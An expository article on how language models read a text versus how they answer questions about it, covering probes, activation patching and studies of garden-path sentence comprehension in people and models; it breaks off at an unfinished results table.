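# Gaps between how language models read a text and how they answer questions about it

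## How a language model reads a text and answers a question about it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and the same network answers questions about a text it has just processed. A change to the network's internal computation can alter its answers about a text without altering how it continues that text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example with one of Anthropic's Claude models. Given a short Spanish passage, the model continues it in fluent Spanish. It still does so after researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in the numbers it computes while processing the question, but it then answers "French" when asked which language the passage is in.

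When someone gives a model a contract and asks about one of its clauses, the model produces the answer through further computation that begins only after the contract ends. This computation can draw on the wrong part of what the model worked out from the text, or use the right part poorly. People usually take the answer as a sign of how the model read the contract, which is often but not always fair.

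### From tokens to an answer

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. In the lowest layer, a hidden state holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model generates an answer this way, one token at a time.

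The design is called the transformer, and it goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer does two things. A small network processes every position separately, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. For attention, the model computes three vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then receives a weighted sum of values:

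$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the more $v_j$ contributes to the output at position $i$. Both sums stop at $i$, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This restriction is called the causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues enforced it by setting the match with every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight.

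If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt "Ana lent the drill to Ben. Who has the drill? Answer:" has the text at positions 1 to 7, the question at positions 8 to 12, and "Answer:" at positions 13 and 14. The hidden states at position 4, "drill", can draw only on "Ana lent the drill". They can't encode at any layer that Ben has the drill, because "Ben" comes two positions later. Position 6 is the first position where a hidden state can combine the lender, the drill and the borrower.

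The question's tokens, at positions 8 to 14, get their own hidden states. In every layer they can attend to positions 1 to 7, but the states at positions 1 to 7 don't depend on the question. This follows by induction over the layers. The input vector at position $i$ depends only on token $i$ and its place in the prompt. If the states of one layer at positions up to $i$ depend only on tokens 1 to $i$, the same holds for the next layer, since attention sums over just those positions and the small network looks at one position at a time. If we replace the question with "Who owns the drill?", the states at positions 1 to 7 therefore stay the same, and the model has to use them to answer "Ana" instead of "Ben".

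Commercial services rely on this property. According to its prompt caching documentation, OpenAI stores the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens. With GPT-5.6 and later models, a developer can have them computed before the user asks a first question.

The reading-time representation is what the hidden states at the text's positions encode before the model processes any later question. The readout is the computation that turns hidden states into an answer. The answer comes from the last position, here the colon at position 14, after the last layer. As Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026), information about the text can reach that position through the question's positions or directly, since the last position also attends to the text in every layer. A wrong answer can therefore originate in the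 text's hidden states or anywhere along these routes.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

A model may also have been trained on a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in the matrices that compute queries, keys, values and everything else, and these stay fixed while the model answers. A sentence in the prompt produces hidden states that exist only for that prompt, and the tokens of the question can attend to them individually. If the sentence appeared only in the training data, there are no such hidden states to attend to, only a slight change in weights that were also shaped by all the other training data.

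In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), then tested what the models could infer from it. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, though there were exceptions. The best-known failure to generalize from training is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot get from B back to A. The fine-tuned models in this study could still handle some reversed facts when these were part of a larger structure of knowledge.

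*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses the same scale to measure memory in weights and memory in prompts. On average, a memory contributes to a prediction the information it stores about the query, plus a correction of the model's general expectations about outputs, minus a loss. Even an irrelevant context can supply the correction. The loss is the amount by which the prediction falls short of the best one that this memory would allow. It is the readout problem in information-theoretic terms, and it arises for both weights and prompts.

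### Answers, probes and interventions

The easiest way to get evidence of how a model read a text is to ask it a comprehension question whose correct answer depends on the correct reading. But the answer reflects both the reading and the readout, the step that turns the reading into an answer. A wrong answer may come from an error in either step, and a right answer may be a guess.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a text's label from the model's hidden states rather than from its answer. To train one, researchers run the model on many labeled texts and save the hidden states at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ from a hidden state $h$ and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on texts not used in its training.

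Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers* how good a probe accuracy of 87.8% is, which can't be answered without a comparison. If 85% of the texts have the same label, a probe that ignores the hidden states can reach 85% by always predicting that label. Probes also recover a good deal of information from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe may memorize its training data. To detect memorization, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to do well by this measure and more complex ones poorly, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

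Interventions change the hidden states and record what happens to the answer. In activation patching, the new values come from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the values at one chosen place with the saved ones.
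3. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the ordinary Colosseum run.
4. Repeat for other places in the network.

Where the scores shift toward "Paris", the copied values carry the difference between the two landmarks in a form that the rest of the network uses. The experiment gives no information about what the two prompts share, such as being in English, because that stays constant.

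The direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying states from a run with the right answer into a run with an altered prompt tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from the altered run into the intact one tests whether the right answer needs the states that are overwritten. These tests can disagree. Suppose that in the drill prompt the states at "Ben" and at the full stop both carry the borrower's name, and that either is enough for the right answer. Overwriting one of them with states from "Ana lent the drill to Cal" leaves the answer at "Ben", even though the model uses both. If the answer instead needs both, copying only one of them into the Cal run does not restore "Ben". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information is elsewhere. That conclusion is premature, because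 the output can also stay unchanged when the copied states hold only part of what the answer needs.

Patching one place at a time also cannot show what happens when two connected components vary independently, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* If component A feeds component B, patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its normal value. For idealized linear connections and interactions up to the third degree, such experiments miss 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms with two components and 71.4% with five. This limitation may matter less in practice. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model, changing an upstream component altered the measured effect of a downstream one by only 2.62% in the median run.

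### Encoded and used

A language model encodes information if a probe can decode it from the model's hidden states, and uses that information if changing it changes the answer. A model may not use all the information it encodes, but much early work with probes inferred use from encoding.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a property that doesn't help a network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one such network, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks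 started with. When the researchers gave the same type of network random word vectors instead and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing information. They worked with BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for some property, removed from the hidden states the directions that the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and went on until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words:

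| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Beginning of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT uses parts of speech. A probe can detect where phrases begin, but erasing that information does no harm, so at this point in the network it is encoded but not used.

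Two details weaken the result. Word prediction accuracy was as high as 94% because the word to be predicted was in BERT's input. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, erasing the beginnings of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a small drop, but larger than the 0.25 points for random directions. The erasures were also made just before the final prediction, so earlier layers may well have used phrase boundaries. Neither BERT nor the networks of Ravichander and colleagues have a causal mask, but the objection applies to any network because it concerns a step in the reasoning.

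Sometimes a probe does find information that the model uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. A successful probe suggests that a model may use the information, but an intervention still has to test this for each task separately. In the Spanish example, editing the states affected how the model named the language but not how it continued the text.

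### Ranking and threshold

A model can also fail a comprehension test for a more mundane reason. Behind a yes-or-no answer stands a score, for instance the probability of "yes", and a decision threshold above which the model answers "yes". Suppose that a model judges six statements about a text, and that its threshold is 0.5:

| Statement | Probability of "yes" | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 0.9 |
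|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| True | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| True | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| False | 0.88 | yes | no |
| False | 0.83 | yes | no |
| False | 0.79 | yes | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model answers "yes" six times and is right three times, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than coin flips. Yet every true statement has a higher score than every false one. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this ordering. It is the chance that a random positive case (here, a true statement) scores higher than a random negative case (a false one), with ties counting as half. Three true and three false statements form nine pairs, and all nine are in the right order, so the AUC is 9/9 = 1. Moving the threshold to 0.9 makes every answer correct without changing the scores. If the third true statement had scored 0.81 instead of 0.92, it would have ranked below two of the false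 ones, and the AUC would be 7/9, or about 0.78.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to be higher for the wrong texts. A bad threshold cannot cause this because, as Laubrock points out, a bias toward one answer shifts the threshold equally for all texts and cannot make the evidence stronger for the wrong ones. Researchers can also compare what a model encodes with what it reads out on the same scale, by computing an AUC for a probe and another for the model's own answers on the same texts.

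Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested Pythia-70m, a very small open model, on balanced yes-or-no questions about sentences that are easy to misread. Its accuracy was exactly 50%. The model often gave the same answer whatever the question, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the scores behind its answers distinguished the right readings from the wrong ones.

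## Garden-path sentences and questions about them

The sentences on which Pythia-70m scored 50% are garden-path sentences. These are grammatical, but their beginnings suggest a structure that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", but it must be the subject of the next word, "ran". In the correct reading, the man hunted something unnamed while the deer ran into the woods.

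Linguists call this type NP/Z. The noun phrase (NP) looks like the object of the first verb, but that verb turns out to have no object (Z, for zero). A comma after "hunted" removes the ambiguity. In the NP/S type, the noun phrase also looks like an object, but it turns out to be the subject of an embedded sentence (S). An example from *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) is "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", which at first seems to say that a girl found a lamb. Adding "that" after "found" would prevent the misreading. NP/S sentences slow readers down less than NP/Z sentences do.

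Language models also predict words that fit the wrong structure. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that in one type of garden-path sentence, the words that settle the structure have a surprisal about 4 bits higher for GPT-2 than the same words in an unambiguous version. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so GPT-2 gives those words about one-sixteenth of the probability it gives them in the unambiguous version. This difference is still too small to explain how much people slow down. Surprisal also measures only what the model predicts while reading, and a model that then switches to the right structure might still answer questions about the sentence wrongly.

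### What people answer

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, asked students about garden-path sentences in five experiments. In one, 36 students read each sentence at their own pace, then answered a question without seeing the sentence again. After "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", 28.6% answered "yes" to "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The figure rose to 43.7% when "that was brown and graceful" followed "the deer", which made readers hold the wrong structure for longer. In control versions of the two sentences, where Bill hunted a pheasant, 10.7% and 16.3% answered "yes". The students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

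Some of these answers may be sensible guesses. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting that deer, however one parses the sentence. To exclude such guesses, Christianson and colleagues used verbs like "dress". "Anna dressed" can only mean that she dressed herself, so someone who has fully understood "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" has no reason to think that she dressed the baby. Two groups of 16 students read sentences with both kinds of verb. For the first group, the comparison sentences had the two clauses in reverse order, and for the second they had a comma. The percentages of wrong "yes" answers were:

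| Verb | Garden path (first group) | Clauses reversed | Garden path (second group) | With comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like "dress" | 65.6% | 12.5% | 57.3% | 11.5% |
| Like "write" | 75.0% | 49.0% | 71.9% | 41.7% |

The garden path therefore causes many errors that guessing can't explain. But with ordinary verbs such as "write" or "hunt", more than 40% of the answers were "yes" even without a garden path. This matters for the tests of language models below, most of which use ordinary verbs.

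The students had partly understood the sentences. In an experiment with sentences like "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", they were wrong 62.1% of the time about whether Harry chewed the steak, but only 11.7% of the time about whether it fell. They usually took the steak as the subject of "fell", but often still treated it as the object of "chewed". Christianson and colleagues call such comprehension "good enough", meaning that readers revise their interpretation until the sentence seems to make sense, and may stop before the revision is complete.

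Psychologists disagree about why people answer questions about garden-path sentences incorrectly. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) concluded from eye tracking that readers build the full correct structure but don't completely erase the incorrect one they built first. Markus Bader and Michael Meng hold that readers always arrive at the correct reading, and that wrong answers come from errors in retrieving it from memory.

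### What models answer

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models the same questions about NP/Z sentences. They varied the order of the clauses, the plausibility of the noun as an object (a man hunting a deer versus a child), and the type of verb. Ten people answered each of the 456 combinations of sentence and question, and each person saw only one test sentence, so practice could not help. The models, from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, received eight versions of each prompt, with solved examples that contained no garden paths.

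People were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" and 37.0% of the time on questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, followed by the largest Gemma 2 model with 74%. Like people, many models made more errors after garden-path sentences and when the noun was a plausible object, and the order of the clauses affected their accuracy most with verbs like "dress".

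Besides asking yes-or-no questions, Amouyal and colleagues had the models split each sentence in two. The correct result for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." They counted a paraphrase as wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Almost all models were right more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reversed, and every model did worse on garden paths. The probability that a model gave to the correct yes-or-no answer partly predicted whether its paraphrase of the same sentence would be correct, with an average AUC of 0.70 (0.60 to 0.77 for individual models). Misreading the sentence the same way in both tasks would produce this relationship, but so would anything else that makes a sentence difficult in both, such as a very plausible object.

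The researchers also had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the sentences, and sorted the pictures by hand. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog. With the clauses reversed, it drew the scene correctly. Across all the sentences, pictures of the wrong reading were more common for garden-path sentences, especially those with verbs like "wash". This shows that the effect isn't limited to yes-or-no answers, though DALL-E 3's pictures aren't evidence of how o1-preview or Gemma read a sentence.

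A follow-up by Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, covers 31 models and seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. At low thinking effort, GPT-5 was right 46.8% of the time on garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly burden working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

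The results for the comparison sentences, which appear in an appendix, complicate this explanation. These are accuracies without thinking, or with low thinking effort for the OpenAI models:

| Model | NP/Z garden path | Clauses reversed | NP/S garden path | With "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Instruct | 17% | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 18% | 63% | 16% | 52% |
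| o3 | 49% | 37% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% | 45% | 53% |

GPT-5's accuracy on NP/Z sentences was 32% with the garden path and 27% without it, so the garden path doesn't explain the low score. More likely, GPT-5 infers from "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" that he was hunting the deer, which counts as an error. In their first paper, Amouyal and colleagues say that the accurate answer would be "not necessarily". They explain the missing difference in the strongest models by saying that these do equally well on both versions, but GPT-5 does badly on both. The NP/S questions have a similar problem. The expected answer to whether a policeman who "saw the lights were off" saw the lights is "no", and one can reasonably disagree. Among the models in the table, only o3-mini shows a large garden-path effect on both types.

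High thinking effort raised GPT-5's accuracy by 55 percentage points on NP/Z sentences, to about 87%, and by 47 points on NP/S sentences, to about 92%. GPT-5 may have parsed the sentences better, or inferred that the question calls for a strictly logical answer. We can't distinguish these explanations from accuracy alone. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on NP/Z sentences by 27 points.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and today's strongest models may well do better. In newer work on smaller open models, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports that they answer "yes" much more often after a garden-path sentence than after the same sentence with a comma, so inference from the content can't be the whole explanation. Ding also reports that the abandoned reading affects text that follows the sentence, but that this effect is not related to the wrong answers.

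### Features that carry the two readings

Hanna and Mueller examined what Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2b (about 2 billion) represent while reading. They began with fragments that stop while the structure is still ambiguous. After an NP/Z fragment such as "After the politician signed the bill", continuing with a comma indicates the garden-path reading, in which "the bill" is the object of "signed". Continuing with "was" indicates that "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. For NP/S fragments such as "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop takes the place of the comma. Both models preferred the garden-path reading for NP/Z fragments and the other reading for NP/S fragments.

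To find out what these preferences depend on, Hanna and Mueller needed units that they could interpret. Single neurons are often unsuitable because they respond to several unrelated things. Other researchers had found one that was active for song meanings, for objects in containers and for historical dates. Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that breaks down a vector $x$ from inside the language model into features:

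$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the second equation rebuilds $x$ from the active features. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most features at zero. Because only a few features are active for each word, a feature tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The autoencoders for Pythia-70m have 32,768 features each.

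The next step was to find the features that affect the continuation. Let $m$ be the probability of the garden-path continuation minus that of the other one. The effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when one sets the feature to zero, but running the model again for every feature would take too long. Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect from slopes:

$$\text{effect}\approx a\cdot\left(\text{average of }\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\text{ between }0\text{ and }a\right)$$

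Here $a$ is the feature's activation, and the slope $\partial m/\partial a$ is how fast $m$ changes with it. If a feature has an activation of 0.4 and $m$ rises on average by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.2. A standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the slopes for all features in one pass. Since a slope can change as the activation goes from $a$ to zero, the method averages it over about ten intermediate values.

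In Pythia-70m, 65 features passed a cutoff of 0.1 for NP/Z and 155 did for NP/S. Each set of features, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit. Hanna and Mueller inspected every feature by hand. Most in the lower layers only detect single words, such as "the". In higher layers, they found features for subjects of embedded clauses, for object nouns, and for places where a subordinate clause could end. The last kind separates the two NP/Z readings well, because the first clause can end at "bill" in the garden-path reading of the fragment but ends at "signed" in the other.

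They then tested whether the model uses these features as their labels suggest. On NP/Z fragments, they set the subject features to a high value at the final noun, set the object features to zero, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun to the verb. Pythia-70m then preferred "was". On NP/S fragments, the opposite changes made it prefer the garden-path reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held for almost 16,000 further sentences, although the features came from only 24 sentences of each type.

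In Gemma-2-2b, similar changes also reversed the preference in NP/Z sentences. The NP/S result is less convincing. The garden-path continuation's probability rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, while the probability of "was" fell to one in a billion. The model probably preferred some third continuation, as Hanna and Mueller acknowledge.

When Pythia-70m reads an ambiguous fragment, features for both readings are active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41 for each reading and sentence type. A probe trained to recognize grammatical relations also gives both readings a substantial probability at every layer except the last, where it works poorly. But the probe gives some probability to the impossible reading even when a fragment is unambiguous. The active features are better evidence that the model keeps both structures available, because changing them changes how the model continues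 the fragment.

### Do the answers use the reading?

If a model has represented both structures when the deciding word arrives, it can reach a correct answer in two ways, which Hanna and Mueller call repair and reanalysis, after theories of human reading. In repair, the model selects the features that fit from those it computed earlier for subjects and objects. In reanalysis, it does not use those features and starts again from ones that are neutral between the readings, such as those for words and parts of speech, and may build a new structure from them.

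To test this, they gave Gemma-2-2b complete sentences with the balanced yes-or-no questions that Pythia-70m had failed. Gemma-2-2b answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for NP/S sentences (40 of 48) and 70.9% for NP/Z sentences (34 of 48). There were 24 sentences of each type, with two questions about each sentence.

They then used the same method to find the circuit of features that affect the answer, with $m$ as the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This circuit and the one for continuing fragments shared 0% of their combined features for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. The features with the strongest effects on the answer were unrelated to either reading. Many simply favored "Yes" or "No", and those that favored "Yes" were often active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

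Changing the features from the first circuit also had little effect on the accuracy of the answers, although strengthening the subject features and switching off the object features should have raised it, and the reverse should have lowered it. In another test, Hanna and Mueller removed the ten features that most favored one reading or the other. Removing those that favored the garden-path reading of NP/Z fragments produced only one more correct answer on NP/Z questions, raising accuracy from 70.9% to 72.9%.

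They conclude that Gemma-2-2b does neither repair nor reanalysis. Repair would reuse the earlier features, which the model does not do. Reanalysis in people would produce a new syntactic structure, but the features behind the model's answers are not syntactic. By this account, the model has a usable reading of the sentence but answers the question without using it.

The experiments support this conclusion less strongly than the overlap of almost zero suggests. One reason is that the circuits leave out most of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller checked how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the preference of the full model $M$ by computing its faithfulness:

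$$F=\text{average of }\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$m(C)$ is the preference when only the circuit's features are active, $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with all features off, and $m$ now compares the scores of the two continuations before they are converted into probabilities. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model. In Gemma-2-2b, the circuits for continuing fragments reached 0.07 for NP/S and 0.23 for NP/Z. In Pythia-70m, the values were 0.20 and 3.48. The 3.48 probably means that the circuit lacks many features that favor the garden path. The Gemma-2-2b circuits have 179 and 182 features, and getting close to 1 would take more than a thousand, too many to inspect by hand. The answers could depend on many weaker features that represent the reading, and neither the overlap nor the interventions would reveal this.

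The overlap also depends on the cutoffs. Hanna and Mueller kept features with an effect above 0.12 on the continuation and above 0.05 on the answer. A feature just below either value doesn't count as shared, even if it matters for both tasks. A difference in size between the circuits also limits the overlap. If all 182 features of one circuit were part of another with 1,820, the overlap would be only 10%.

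The two circuits inevitably differ somewhat because they explain different outputs. One explains the choice between a comma and "was" right after a noun, and the other explains the choice between "Yes" and "No" at the end of a question. Features that favor "Yes" have large effects in the second task and hardly any in the first, even in a model that answers from a perfect reading. A useful baseline would be the same comparison for ordinary sentences that the model reads and answers correctly. If the overlap is also close to zero for those, a low overlap for garden-path sentences isn't specific to them. Hanna and Mueller don't report such a baseline.

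The interventions are stronger evidence than the overlap, since the same kinds of features that change the continuation barely change the answers. But a shift in the probability of "Yes" affects accuracy only if it crosses the decision threshold. One result also suggests that the answers do depend on the reading. Hanna and Mueller had found features for a third type of garden path, such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime". Accuracy on NP/Z questions, originally 70.9%, rose to 79.2% when they removed the features that favored the wrong reading of such sentences and fell to 60.4% when they removed those that favored the right reading. These changes amount to four more correct answers and five fewer, so they may be chance.

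Features that favor "Yes" or "No" also can't explain an accuracy of 83.3% by themselves, because a fixed preference gives 50% on balanced questions. Something has to activate the "Yes" features for the right questions. It could be a superficial cue in the wording or the model's reading of the sentence, carried by features too weak to pass the cutoff.

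## Misreadings that persist after the sentence has corrected them

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the causal mask keeps "ran" from changing the hidden states at "the deer". Those states are the same as in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer, because the two sentences are identical up to that point. Only the states from "ran" onward can encode that "the deer" begins a new clause.

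Later positions in the text can draw on both sets of states. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that models reading short stories store information at certain words before any question appears, and that later positions retrieve it when needed. After "woods", the architecture means a model can use either the states that mark the deer as an object or the newer states that encode the correct reading. Ding tested which of these happens in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

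### Priming with a garden-path sentence

The test builds on structural priming, the tendency to reuse the grammatical structure of a recent sentence even with different words. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) had people read a garden-path sentence, then finish a new one that began, for example, with "While the nurse washed". In the first experiment, people gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% after a version of the garden-path sentence with a comma. The object reading influenced their completions even though the garden-path sentence had ruled it out.

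Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) found in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* that language models, like people, show more structural priming when the first sentence (the prime) has an unexpected structure. An appendix to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes the two main explanations of priming in people. In residual activation, a structure stays active for a while after use. In error-driven learning, readers adjust their expectations in proportion to how badly they predicted the sentence. In its standard form, only error-driven learning predicts the stronger effect of unexpected structures.

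The two explanations also predict opposite effects after a garden-path prime. If the object reading stays active, objects should become more likely in later sentences. If the model learns from its error, they should become less likely, because the error occurs at "ran", where the object reading fails.

### Measuring what remains of the object reading

After each prime, Ding measured how strongly a model prefers to attach the noun of a new sentence as an object:

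$$L=\log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

Both strings contain the same words, and a higher $L$ means a stronger preference for the nurse washing the baby. Comparing $L$ after the garden path with $L$ after its comma version would not be enough, since a model might simply pick up the habit of leaving out commas. Ding therefore added two primes with a verb that can't take an object. The values of $L$ in this table are invented for illustration:

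| Prime | Illustrative $L$ |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.5 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.6 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.8 |
| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | 1.7 |

The residue is what remains of the garden path's effect after subtracting the effects of the comma and the verb:

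$$A_L=(L_{\text{hunted}}-L_{\text{slept}})-(L_{\text{hunted+comma}}-L_{\text{slept+comma}})$$

With the invented numbers, $A_L=(1.5-0.5)-(-0.6+0.8)=0.8$. The punctuation is the same within each bracket, so $A_L$ measures only what appears when the comma is absent and the first verb also allows an object. Those are the conditions under which a reader forms the object reading and then has to abandon it. Replacing the first prime with the last gives the effect of a real object, $(1.7-0.5)-0.2=1.0$, so the illustrative residue is 80% of that effect.

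The actual residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or 76% of the effect of a real object, which roughly doubles the odds of attaching the noun as an object. Ding used 93 garden-path sentences with their controls, and paired each with 78 to 92 new sentences that shared no content words with it. The residue was positive in all 22 models tested on this set, and its 95% interval excluded zero in all but Pythia-160M. On 48 more garden paths, which Ding had set aside until the analysis was final, the residue was again positive in all 22 models, with a median of 0.36 nats. On sentences from the study by Christianson and colleagues, the median was 1.05 nats. For NP/S sentences, the residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats. Even a real object in an NP/S sentence had little effect on the new sentences, which were all of the NP/Z type.

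Two more primes tested simpler explanations. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma after "hunted", but "they" can't be an object. If models only copied the punctuation, this prime would have as large an effect as the garden path. The garden path's effect was larger by 0.47 nats on average, about two thirds of the residue. The other prime, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the string "hunted the deer", but "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted" there. Its median effect was 12% of the residue, but it reached 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, much of the residue may come from the three adjacent words rather than an analysis of the whole clause.

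Traces of the misreading also appear in text that the models write. Ding found more completions with an object in 11 of 12 models, with an average increase of 5.0 percentage points across all 12. The simpler comparison from the human experiment, between the garden-path sentence and its version with a comma, gave the opposite result for most Llama and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B wrote completions with an object 17.6 percentage points less often after the garden path. This happened because models imitate the prime. Up to 29% of their completions were garden-path sentences without a comma, in which the noun turns out not to be an object. When these were excluded, all 12 models wrote completions with an object more often after the garden path.

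### Adaptation toward the correct reading

This imitation is a sign of a second effect, which Ding calls adaptation. Adaptation shows most clearly in a model's surprisal at a later garden path. Let $S$ be the surprisal of "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby". If a model expects the baby to be an object, "cried" is less predictable, so the residue alone should raise $S$. The same four-prime contrast applied to $S$ averaged only 0.05 nats and was clearly positive in five models and clearly negative in four.

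Ding explains the small average by two opposing effects. The more strongly a model predicted an object after "hunted", the larger the residue was. The more that leaving out the comma increased the surprise at "ran", the smaller the residue on $S$ was, in 21 of 22 models. To test whether surprise causes this reduction, Ding kept the beginning of each prime fixed and varied only the continuation, so that the object reading was equally strong but the word that ruled it out was more or less surprising. A more surprising word reduced the residue on $S$ in the three models where Ding had predicted this, and had almost no effect in the two where Ding had predicted none. However, on the 48 held-out garden paths, the relation with surprise held in only 9 of 15 models.

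### Where the two effects come from

To locate the effects, Ding used activation patching on nine models. In the garden-path prime, the states at "the deer" gave way to those from the comma version, where the deer is already a subject, and the model recomputed the rest of the prime. The new sentence then drew on the replaced states either only at "the deer" or only at the main clause, "ran into the woods". Everywhere else it drew on the original ones. These are the results for four of the models:

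| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing the main clause | Change on $S$, "the deer" | Change on $S$, main clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
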